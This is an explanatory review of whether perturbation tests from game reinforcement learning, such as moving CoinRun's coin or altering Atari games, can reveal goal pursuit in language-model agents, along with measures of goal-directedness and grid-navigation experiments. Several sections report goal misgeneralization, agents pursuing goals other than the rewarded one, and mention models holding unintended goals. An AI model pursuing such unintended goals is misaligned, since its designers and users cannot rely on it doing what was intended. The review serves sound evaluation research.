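# Whether perturbation tests from game reinforcement learning can detect goal pursuit in language-model agents

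## What do perturbation tests show about game-trained agents?

An agent is a computer program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. In a perturbation test, researchers take a game that an agent plays well, change the layout, rules or starting state, and watch how the agent's behaviour changes. The method comes from work on agents that learn a game by playing it repeatedly. Language models, programs that learn to predict text, now play games too, which raises the question of whether the same tests can detect goal pursuit in them.

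For these tests, an agent pursues a goal if it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about a particular outcome, and would choose other actions if those would bring it about instead. Watching an agent win an unchanged game cannot establish this, because a program that repeats a winning routine may make the same moves as one that aims to win. The two should act differently once a tester changes the game so that the routine no longer works.

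### Learning a game from reward

Game-trained agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the game gives it a reward (usually points), and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. This produces a policy, a rule that chooses the agent's next action from what it currently observes. One run of the game is an episode, which in an arcade game may include several lives. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues published a neural network that learned joystick actions for Atari 2600 games such as Pong and Breakout directly from the screen's raw pixels, according to Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020).

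Reward shapes the agent's policy during training, and the trained network maps screens to joystick moves. Nobody writes a goal into the network, so an observer has to infer any goal from how the agent plays. In the tests that follow, the researchers stopped training before they changed the game, so the agent's policy stayed fixed.

### Changing the start, the layout or the rules

In *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt three Atari games so that a researcher could pause play, edit the game state and resume. Their case studies include an example of each kind of perturbation.

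One test varied the starting state in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The ball's launch angle changed in steps of five degrees around the full circle. The agent coped with most angles, even ones it may never have encountered in training. It scored nothing when the ball started horizontally, but no player could have scored, because the ball bounces from side to side and never reaches the bricks.

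They also changed Breakout's layout to test earlier researchers' suggestion that trained agents deliberately dig a tunnel through the wall. A tunnel helps because the ball then bounces around above the wall and clears many bricks quickly. Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column and measured how long the agent took to hit the last one, repeating this for every brick. An agent trying to dig a tunnel should have aimed for the remaining brick wherever it was. This agent cleared a single central column very quickly and a few nearby bricks more slowly, and it took about equally long to hit each of the others, because it was sending the ball to the same predictable places whatever the wall looked like.

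Tosch and colleagues changed how the enemies move in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. In the original, enemies travel in fixed loops. The new rules included one under which an enemy chases the player on sight.

### Making the game easier

An agent's score may fall after a change because the new game is harder. This is the capability confound, in which an agent may fail because it cannot reach a goal rather than because it does not pursue it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by making games easier, for example by weakening the opponent or removing obstacles. If an agent plays worse after such a change, added difficulty cannot explain the drop.

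The changes came from HackAtari, a tool the same group had released a year earlier (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024). The Atari games are not open source, so the group worked out which cells of the console's memory store which properties of the game, such as a car's speed or a paddle's position, and overwrote those cells during play.

Pong, in which two paddles return a ball, shows what this can uncover. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that make decisions using human-readable quantities, such as the vertical distance between two objects. The Pong agent relied on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works well in the original game because the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and the ball flickers on the screen. Importance maps, which show what parts of the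 screen influence a network's decision, had not revealed this. For ordinary deep networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a competent player.

The test that exposes an agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle makes the opponent stand still after returning the ball, until the agent hits it back. This doesn't hurt a player who watches the ball. In the 2025 tests, the score of an agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. The score of an agent trained with a different algorithm, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6, so some agents learn to depend on the opponent's paddle and others largely don't.

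Delfosse and colleagues compared people and agents on 15 games, each in its original and altered form. The analysis covers 128 of the 160 participants who completed the experiment. Human scores rose clearly on 11 of the 15 games, while IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10. This contrast is the main result, and it is strong because the human scores provide a check on whether the variants really were easier. Human scores fell on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, so the results for those two games can't be used to argue that agents fail on easier tasks. It is also unclear how much the players knew about the changes. The consent form mentions "unknown changes", but one of the paper's figures shows a description of the modification, and reading it would give a person an advantage that no pixel-based agent could have.

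A further difficulty is that a game can be easier for people without being easier for a learning algorithm. In the 2024 paper, Delfosse and colleagues not only tested agents from the original game on the variants but also trained fresh PPO agents on the variants, which provides a control for this. The table gives mean scores for six of their nine comparisons.

| Game and change | PPO trained on the original: original game → variant | PPO trained on the variant: variant | Humans: original game → variant |
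|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its return | 16.0 → −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 → 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 → 22.4 |
| Boxing, only one arm | 90.9 → 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 → 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

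In the first four rows, the same algorithm masters the variant when it trains there, so the drop comes from what the agent had learned in the original game, not from the variant's difficulty. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, however, PPO scored zero even after training on the variants, which people found far easier than the originals. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never been rewarded for reaching the end of the level, which is what remains to be done once the enemies or barrels are gone. Those two zeros are therefore weak evidence about what the original agents were aiming for. The human columns also call for some caution because they are based on as few as three players per game.

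### A skilful agent in the wrong place

In most of these results, the agent simply performs worse. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a different kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and scores only by touching a coin, which is worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always against a wall at the right end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

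They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its capabilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The coin still had some effect on the trained agents, which missed it somewhat less often than would an agent that could not see it and only ran into it by chance. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably.

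The moved-coin test could not distinguish between two possible goals for the CoinRun agent, running to the right and reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated them with a second perturbation, in which they made the end wall permeable. The agent carried on through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it, which favors running to the right as the goal.

An agent can also choose between candidate goals in a way that no one would have predicted from the reward. In a maze experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit the training equally well, so whether either is a mistake depends on what the designer intended.

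### Failed skill or different goal

A fall in score after a perturbation therefore supports two readings. The agent may have lost the skill that it needs, or it may be exercising that skill in the service of a different goal. Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a calculation. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did. One can ask how probable it is if it came from an "agent", something that optimises some reward function $R$, and how probable it is if it came from a "device", a fixed policy $d$ that optimises nothing:

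$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward function or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. This means that a goal the designer didn't intend explains the behaviour better than habit does.

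The researchers tried this on a small grid in which the start and the target could each move. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it travelled to the target's old position after the target had moved. It gave 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it began from a different square. So the calculation works where it is feasible, but the researchers concede that it soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are generally hard to choose.

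A rougher substitute for larger games is to measure how well the agent achieves the goal it is suspected of having. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in a maze where a mouse collects keys to open chests and earns a reward only for opening chests. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake. The researchers also scored their agents on levels where the intended and suspected goals require the same behaviour, because an agent that fails there as well is just incompetent.

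By this standard, the Pong result is harder to classify than the CoinRun result. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) present both agents as misaligned. But the Pong agent could still be trying to return the ball and using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is, in which case it has lost a skill. It could also have acquired the goal of staying level with that paddle. Both explanations predict the same movements against a motionless opponent, so no score can distinguish them. The CoinRun agent visibly has the abilities needed to reach the coin, so a different goal is the better explanation, although the agent may fail to recognise a coin that is out of its usual place.

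### How a language model plays

A language-model agent, by contrast, plays through surrounding software called a harness. The harness puts the current state of the game into a form the model can take in, such as a grid of characters or a written description, and usually adds instructions, a list of permitted actions and some record of earlier turns. The model replies in text. The harness extracts an action from that text, a step called parsing, and passes the action to the game. This loop repeats with each new state until the episode ends. *JAXtari* (2026) mentions one such project for Atari, Atari-GPT (2024) by Waytowich and colleagues.

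Langosco and colleagues could identify the habit their agent brought to the test because they had put the coin on the right in every training level. Nobody has an equivalent record for a language model, which can play a game without being trained to play it but may have read rules, guides and worked solutions for it. Good play could therefore come from recalling this material rather than from pursuing a goal. A language model can also use what has happened earlier in the game. The PPO agents in the 2024 Pong test saw only the last four frames, so they kept losing points to a motionless opponent in the same way. A language model with the earlier turns in its input could notice the lost points and change how it plays within the same episode.

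## What would count as evidence of a goal in a language model?

A language model may win a changed game without pursuing the game's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents. Still, a useful test result has to be more probable if the agent pursues the goal than if a rival explanation is true. Even impressive play doesn't help researchers choose between the two explanations if both would produce it equally often.

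### Weighing a result

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the agent pursues the goal, $R$ a rival explanation and $E$ the result of a test. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how much more plausible goal pursuit was than the rival before the test. The likelihood ratio is how much more often goal pursuit would produce this result.

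Two invented examples show how much the choice of test matters. In both, goal pursuit and the rival explanation are the only candidates, and each starts with a probability of 50%. In the first test, the agent has to get through a mirror image of a familiar maze. Suppose it would pass with probability 0.90 if it pursues the goal and 0.85 if the rival explanation is true. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and raises the probability of goal pursuit from 50% to just over 51%.

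The second test inverts a winning condition, for instance by making a player lose at noughts and crosses for completing a line of three. If the agent would pass with probability 0.80 under goal pursuit and 0.10 under the rival explanation, the ratio is 8, and a pass raises the probability of goal pursuit to 89%. Reaching the same probability with mirrored mazes would take 37 passes, even if each pass were independent evidence. Independence is unlikely, because an agent that copes with one mirrored maze without pursuing the goal will probably cope with the next.

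A likelihood ratio depends on which rival explanation the goal hypothesis is compared with. The figure of 0.10 is reasonable if the rival is an agent that replays the usual noughts-and-crosses strategy. It would be far too low if the rival is an agent that does whatever its prompt says and the prompt tells it to avoid completing a line.

### When failure means little

This calculation can also account for the capability confound. In the invented inverted game, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.90, which favours the rival by 4.5 to 1. But suppose there is only an even chance that the agent can play the inverted game, and that it always loses if it can't. Its probability of passing under goal pursuit then drops from 0.80 to 0.40. A pass is still fairly strong evidence for the goal, with a ratio of 4, but a failure now favours the rival by only 1.5 to 1, because an agent that pursues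 the goal but can't play the game will also fail.

So doubts about an agent's ability weaken the evidence from a failed test much more than the evidence from a passed one. Delfosse and colleagues dealt with this by using HackAtari to make games easier. Another option is to test the necessary skills separately. Arghal and colleagues favour a third option, which is to look for information about the goal inside the model as well as in its behaviour.

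### The rivals and what they predict

When a language model appears to pursue a goal, at least four rival explanations matter. One is recall of a known solution, in which the model reproduces winning moves from its training data. Another is imitation, in which the model makes the kind of move people tend to make in such positions, regardless of where it leads. It can do this even in a game that was not in its training data. A third is that the model follows its prompt step by step without considering what the instructions are for.

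The remaining rival explanation is that the agent is attracted to familiar cues, such as keys, coins and doors, which tend to matter in games. Arghal and colleagues asked an agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in a grid. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent could see the whole grid but still picked up the key in 17% of runs.

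These explanations predict different behavior when a tester changes the game. In the last column, the tester tells the agent to bring about a different outcome and changes nothing else.

| Explanation | New layout | New start | New rule | New goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of the goal in the prompt | Finds another route | Plans from the new position | Drops the old strategy if it no longer wins | Chooses moves that suit the new goal |
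| Recall of a known solution | Repeats the known moves, even into walls | Repeats the known opening from the wrong place | Plays the strategy that used to win | Solves the old problem |
| Imitation of usual play | Does well if the layout is ordinary | Does well if the position is common | Plays as people play the original game | Drifts towards the usual goal |
| Step-by-step obedience | Copes as far as the instructions fit the new layout | Copes as far as the instructions fit the new position | Respects the rule but misses what it means for strategy | Follows the new instructions but doesn't fill gaps in them |
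| Attraction to familiar cues | Goes to wherever the cue now is | Goes to the nearest cue | Goes for the cue even if it is now worthless | Goes for the cue rather than the new goal |

Changing the layout or starting position is a good way to test whether an agent is recalling fixed moves. It is less useful for detecting imitation, because imitating ordinary play is often enough to succeed in an ordinary maze. Changing a rule can provide evidence against both explanations if the familiar strategy now loses. If that strategy still wins, the agent's success shows only that it can play the game.

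The result is ambiguous if an agent still heads for the old target after the instructions change. The agent may be recalling a solution, or it may have a goal of its own that the prompt does not override. Moving the old target as well would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent repeating recalled moves would go to the target's previous location instead of following it to the new one.

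There is also no sharp line between recall and skill. A language model may remember a general method for finding a path through any maze, rather than one particular path, and apply it successfully to every new layout. This arguably counts as goal pursuit, because the method takes the target as an input and picks moves according to whether they lead there. Recall is a competing explanation for the model's success only when it produces moves regardless of where they lead.

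### Is following the prompt a rival?

Most language-model agents play towards a goal because someone told them to. On one view, obeying such an instruction is a form of goal pursuit, because pursuing a goal means choosing actions for the sake of an outcome, wherever the goal came from. A courier who plans a route is trying to deliver the parcels even though the company chose the destinations. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) take a compatible position in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, arguing that if an agent receives its task as an instruction, one can fully appreciate its goal-directedness only by including the instruction in the description of its goal.

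The opposite view is that the instruction already explains the behaviour. Seeing a model win on request doesn't show whether it would seek an outcome that nobody asked for, since an obedient model with no aims of its own would win too. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Training may have given the model other goals, such as keeping its answers short, which could conflict with doing the task carefully.

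The two views address different questions, and how much a test can settle depends on the wording of the prompt. If the prompt is "Move right twice, then up", the agent has nothing to work out, and obedience to the instructions could explain its behavior. If the prompt is "Reach the exit", the agent has to choose every move itself, so finding its way through a rearranged maze is evidence that it pursues the goal in the prompt rather than just following steps. This is not evidence that the model would pursue that goal, or any other, without being told to.

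### Measuring against random play

Several groups have tried to quantify goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues start from a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. On their measure, an agent's decisions are goal-directed with respect to that function to the extent that we can predict them by assuming the agent is optimising it.

To make the predictions, they build a set of model policies. For every average utility that an agent could achieve, the set contains the policy that achieves it while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible. This allows for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. They then find the model policy that best predicts the real agent and measure how much better it does than guessing at random. The result is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

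$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of model policies for the utility function $U$, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the agent knows when it makes that decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

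In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy does the same, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so MEG, the difference, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG does not distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it.

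MEG is in effect an average log likelihood ratio against random play. Random play is the easiest alternative to beat, and none of the four explanations in the table is random. An agent that follows a memorised route through a maze would score highly because its moves reliably lead to the exit. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that MEG covers only behaviour under the observed conditions. They suggest that changing the environment might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the observed behaviour, which is the purpose of a perturbation test.

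"Measuring Goal-Directedness" reports that, in a small grid world with a cliff, the best policy's MEG with respect to the full reward fell as the goal grew from one square to four. More policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. A perturbation test has the same drawback if almost any sensible play would win the changed game. The paper also notes that every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough. Scoring a language model against the text it writes would therefore be uninformative, so a tester should look at what happens in the game.

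### Comparing ways of producing a policy

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, let the researcher choose the rival. They imagine different ways of generating a policy. One can pick it at random from all policies, or pick a random reward function and then find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A further option is to use a sparse reward function, which pays off in only a few situations, so that a good policy has to look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is then a likelihood ratio:

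$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{more goal-directed method})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{less goal-directed method})}$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to recognise which method produced a policy. If both methods are equally common among its training examples and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to the more goal-directed method, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

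In randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions, policies with high scores tended to keep more states within reach and to stay in one place less often. Testing language models required a substitute for sparse rewards. Copies of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, were trained on mathematics problems, some with corrections on every token (a word or part of a word) and others with corrections on a single random token in each text. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could largely tell the two groups apart, even after training on a different set of problems. This shows that the classifier can detect how sparse the training signal was. The experiment does not test the assumption that models corrected on one random token are more goal-directed than models corrected on every token.

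### Measuring against the model's own ability

Everitt and colleagues tackle the capability confound head-on. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual}-\text{random}}{\text{best}-\text{random}}$$

Here "actual" is the agent's average result, "random" is the average result of acting at random, and "best" is the highest average that an agent with the same abilities could get. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance. A score of 1 means it makes full use of its abilities, so a weak agent can score 1 on a task it does badly.

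To estimate the best possible result, one study splits a task into subtasks and records the model's errors on each. It then runs 10,000 simulations of an agent that makes such errors but otherwise does everything right.

In their most complex task, the agent must build two towers from blocks so that the lower tower is as high as possible. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high. The agent isn't given their exact heights, but it can measure each block any number of times, with a random error whose standard deviation is 10% of the block's height. The environment also replaces about one building action in five with a random one, and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

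In one run, Gemini 1.5 Flash took five measurements of three blocks and estimated their heights at about 6 cm for block a, 8 cm for b and 6 cm for c. The best arrangement was to leave b on its own and stack the other two, which would have made the shorter tower 8.70 cm high. The model instead put b on top of c, so the shorter tower was block a alone, at 5.77 cm.

A rough calculation shows how the score works. There are three ways to divide the blocks, with lower towers of 5.77 cm, 8.70 cm and the height of c, which the model measured once at 6.05 cm. Choosing at random would thus give about 6.84 cm on average. If full use of the model's abilities would have found the best arrangement, the score for this run is

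$$\frac{5.77-6.84}{8.70-6.84}\approx -0.6$$

which is worse than chance. One run is very noisy, so Everitt and colleagues did 30 runs with each of three, four and five blocks.

The run also illustrates why the subtasks are needed. The model's measurements of about 6, 8 and 6 cm were good enough to show clearly that the tallest block should go by itself, but the model reasoned that it should go with a shorter one, which is a planning mistake. If the model makes the same mistake when its only task is to compare arrangements, it lacks the ability, and the simulated best result will be lower too. If it gets the isolated comparison right, it failed to use an ability it has. In another transcript, which is easier to interpret, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, remarked that it should probably measure them several times, and went ahead without doing so.

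The group tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, so the results don't cover later models. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, while most models fell short on at least some tasks. To check whether longer inputs were the cause, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so input length doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

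According to the online commentary *GDM paper*, the measure was already close to its ceiling, with the two best models above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, so it could hardly show whether later models are more goal-directed. It also works only for tasks that divide neatly into subtasks. Everitt and colleagues add that how the subtasks fit together has to be clear to the model, because otherwise poor planning will look like a lack of goal-directedness.

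This method is useful for perturbation tests mainly because we could use an agent's performance on the separate skills to estimate the probability that it would pass if it pursued the goal. The examples above used made-up values for that probability. However, the method does not rule out the other rival explanations. A model that follows a remembered procedure for stacking blocks could also get full marks.

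### How far behaviour can take an observer

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that observing an agent in one environment is often not enough to determine its choices in another. This holds even if the agent has an internal model of the world, correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the observed environment, and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

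One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two different internal models fit everything the system has done so far, but they lead to opposite choices for the new patients. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the second treatment's advantage according to the system's internal model could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer can't rule out either choice. If the system learns that something has changed but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any action. If the system optimises a proxy for the utility that the observer records, the observer can infer nothing about its choices in the new environment without some assumption about how the proxy and the recorded utility are related.

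This matters for perturbation tests because an agent's behavior depends on both its goals and its beliefs. An agent that does something odd in a changed game may have an unexpected goal, or it may want to win and be wrong about how the game now works. The best answer to this problem is another of their theorems, which shows that the bounds tighten when the agent understands several environments and an observer has data from all of them. Perturbation tests supply this kind of data, so they can narrow the possible explanations, though not to a single one. They do so only if the agent understands the altered games, which a tester would have to check.

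Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples challenge definitions that compare an agent with an optimal one. If a maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. The same problem arises with a stone that cannot move towards the cheese, and with a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

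These cases are less damaging to a comparison between explanations. In each, the agent's choices make no difference to the outcome, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a tester should conclude nothing. MacDermott and colleagues likewise prove that MEG is zero when an agent cannot affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone case, but they think the result for the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. They also allow that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory handle such cases, because it accounts for the agent's limited abilities.

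The objection about granularity is harder to answer. For any goal that fits an agent's behaviour, one can describe a slightly more specific goal that also fits. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. Further perturbations can distinguish some of these goals. A tester could swap the cheese for other food, much as Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agent pass through the end wall and found that it kept running. But one can always draw a finer distinction, so no series of tests will identify one goal as the only candidate.

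Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the idea that such measures are useful, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. This is enough to support a modest claim, such as that the goal of reaching the exit explains an agent's moves better than recall of a known route does. A tester can show this without settling whether the agent wants this exit or any exit, or whether the goal exists as a distinct thing inside the model.

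## Do agents still reach the goal when the layout or start changes?

Arghal and colleagues ran something close to a classic layout test on a language-model agent, explicitly to evaluate its goal-directedness. Most other researchers who put language models in grids were measuring navigation or robustness, so their results are only indirect evidence about goals.

### Finding a route in a visible grid

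The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, moved one square at a time through a grid of text characters, in which A marked its position, G the goal and # a wall. It saw the whole grid on every turn, and the researchers instructed it to reach G in as few steps as possible. Each grid was 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide and had one of six wall densities, ranging from an open room to a maze without loops. There were ten random grids for each combination of width and density, 300 in all, and the agent had ten runs on each grid. A run ended when the agent reached G or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route.

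The researchers worked out the shortest routes with A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, and compared the agent's moves with them. Per-action accuracy is the share of moves in a run that start a shortest route from wherever the agent is standing:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\tau)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{1}\left[a_t\in\pi^*(s_t)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of moves in the run $\tau$, $a_t$ is the move at step $t$, and $\pi^*(s_t)$ is the set of best moves from the square $s_t$. The bracket equals 1 if the move is in that set and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes a wrong step and then immediately steps back loses credit only for the wrong step.

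Average accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. The sharpest drop was between widths 9 and 11, from 95.2% to 84.1%. Wall density had a larger effect on accuracy. The agent made no wrong moves in open rooms, but its accuracy was 84.4% at the second-highest density and 66.6% in the loop-free mazes.

Part of that decline comes from the measure itself. In an open room, two of the four moves are often equally good, whereas a loop-free maze has only one right move at each square, so an agent moving at random would score 25%. The agent's average of 66.6% in the densest mazes was far higher. But a run that reaches the goal within the move limit must have an accuracy of at least two-thirds, so that average suggests that some runs did not reach the goal.

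These figures probably understate what the model can do. Arghal and colleagues set its reasoning effort to "low" because it otherwise failed to finish reasoning about large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

### Mirrored and rotated grids

The researchers then altered the grids in four ways that kept the size, wall density and length of the shortest route the same. They reflected a grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (rows become columns) or swapped the start and the goal. For each change, they compared 300 pairs of grids using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within pairs by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance.

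| Change | Success rate: p-value | Success rate: effect size | Accuracy: p-value | Accuracy: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 0.582 | 0.059 | 0.784 | 0.022 |
| Rotation | 0.311 | 0.103 | 0.838 | 0.016 |
| Start and goal swapped | 0.391 | 0.085 | 0.179 | 0.109 |
| Transposition | 0.949 | 0.006 | 0.602 | 0.042 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. All eight p-values are well above that threshold. Arghal and colleagues conclude that task-relevant information drives the agent's behaviour, rather than incidental features of a particular grid.

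However, a non-significant difference does not prove equal performance. Suppose a change lowers success by two percentage points on average, and the differences between paired grids have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 300 pairs, the standard error is 20/√300, or about 1.2 points, and the test would miss the drop more often than not. To show that performance is practically equal, a tester has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and show that the plausible range of differences lies within it. The effect sizes help a little, since none is much above 0.1, which counts as small on the scale commonly used with this test. But they are standardised, so they don't give the agent's gain or loss in percentage points.

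A more serious problem with averaging over random grids is that it can hide even an extreme directional bias. Suppose an agent succeeds only when the goal is to its right. Reflection turns every grid it can solve into one it can't, and vice versa. If the goal is on the left as often as on the right in the original grids, the gains and losses cancel out and the test shows no difference. The same can happen when the tester swaps the start and the goal. Grouping the pairs by the goal's original direction would expose the bias, as would looking at the absolute differences.

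### What else would pass a mirrored grid?

Moving the coin in CoinRun breaks a regularity from training, but reflecting a random maze does not, because the agent is unlikely to have seen either version before. The agent's success on the original 300 grids is therefore the main evidence that it isn't recalling a known route, and the mirrored grids add little to that evidence.

Attraction to a cue is harder to rule out as an explanation. A program that always stepped towards the letter G, without planning, would reach it every time in an open room and in the room's mirror image. It would get stuck in a maze, where the path to the goal often leads away from it first. The dense mazes are therefore more informative than the reflections, even though the agent scored worse in them. Running this greedy program through the same mazes would show how much of the agent's 66.6% required planning. The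 agent also made detours to a useless key, which is another reason to take this explanation seriously.

The prompt names a destination rather than a route, so it is less plausible here that the agent is just following step-by-step instructions. But the goal square is still marked and named after each of the four changes, so these tests can't show whether the agent would choose different moves for a different goal. Naming another square while keeping the grid the same would test that directly.

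### When part of the map is hidden

Arghal and colleagues had planned to repeat the whole series on partly hidden grids, where the agent could see up to three squares away unless a wall blocked the view. Squares it had seen stayed visible, and it also received its past moves and the full conversation so far. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither high reasoning effort nor a record of its earlier reasoning solved the problem.

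The researchers tried GPT-5.1-Thinking to see whether a stronger model would cope. It didn't walk into walls, but like the weaker model, it backtracked needlessly and entered known dead ends. Both models' written reasoning dealt almost entirely with the current position and rarely with past moves. The researchers dropped the experiment and published no success rates for it.

GPT-OSS-20B's wandering is an example of the capability confound. The instruction to reach the goal had not changed, and the model had followed it well when it could see everything. It most likely wandered because it could not keep track of what it had explored, but an agent that had stopped pursuing the goal might wander in much the same way.

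*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. It tested GPT-OSS-20B on partly hidden grids of only 5×5 squares, where the model could see the four adjacent squares and whatever it had already discovered. The model reached the goal within 24 steps on 54.57% of the maps, and in 32.5% of runs it moved back and forth between the same squares at least once.

The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to rank the four moves by the remaining distance to the goal on the known map. At 37.5% of the decision points, the agent preferred a worse move although the probe could identify the best one. The agent may have had the information it needed and failed to use it, which Everitt and colleagues would count against its goal-directedness rather than its ability. But the failure could also reflect limited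 ability, because the model may be unable to act on information that a trained classifier can extract, and turning information into a move is itself an ability.

Other experiments show that some models reach a goal on a hidden map. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tested nine models on three layouts of 19×21 squares. Each model saw a 5×5 window around itself and kept the parts of the map it had uncovered. It knew from the start where the goal was and had 400 steps to get there. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of Arghal and colleagues' model, reached the goal in every run on all three layouts, while an agent moving at random succeeded in 3% to 8% of runs.

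These results are compatible with the failures in the fog, because a model can backtrack needlessly and still reach the goal within a generous limit, and Arghal and colleagues' agent first had to find out where the goal was. When Sandfuchs and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B to uncover a whole map instead of reaching a known square, and gave it no worked examples in its prompt, it revealed only 58.56% of the hardest layout.

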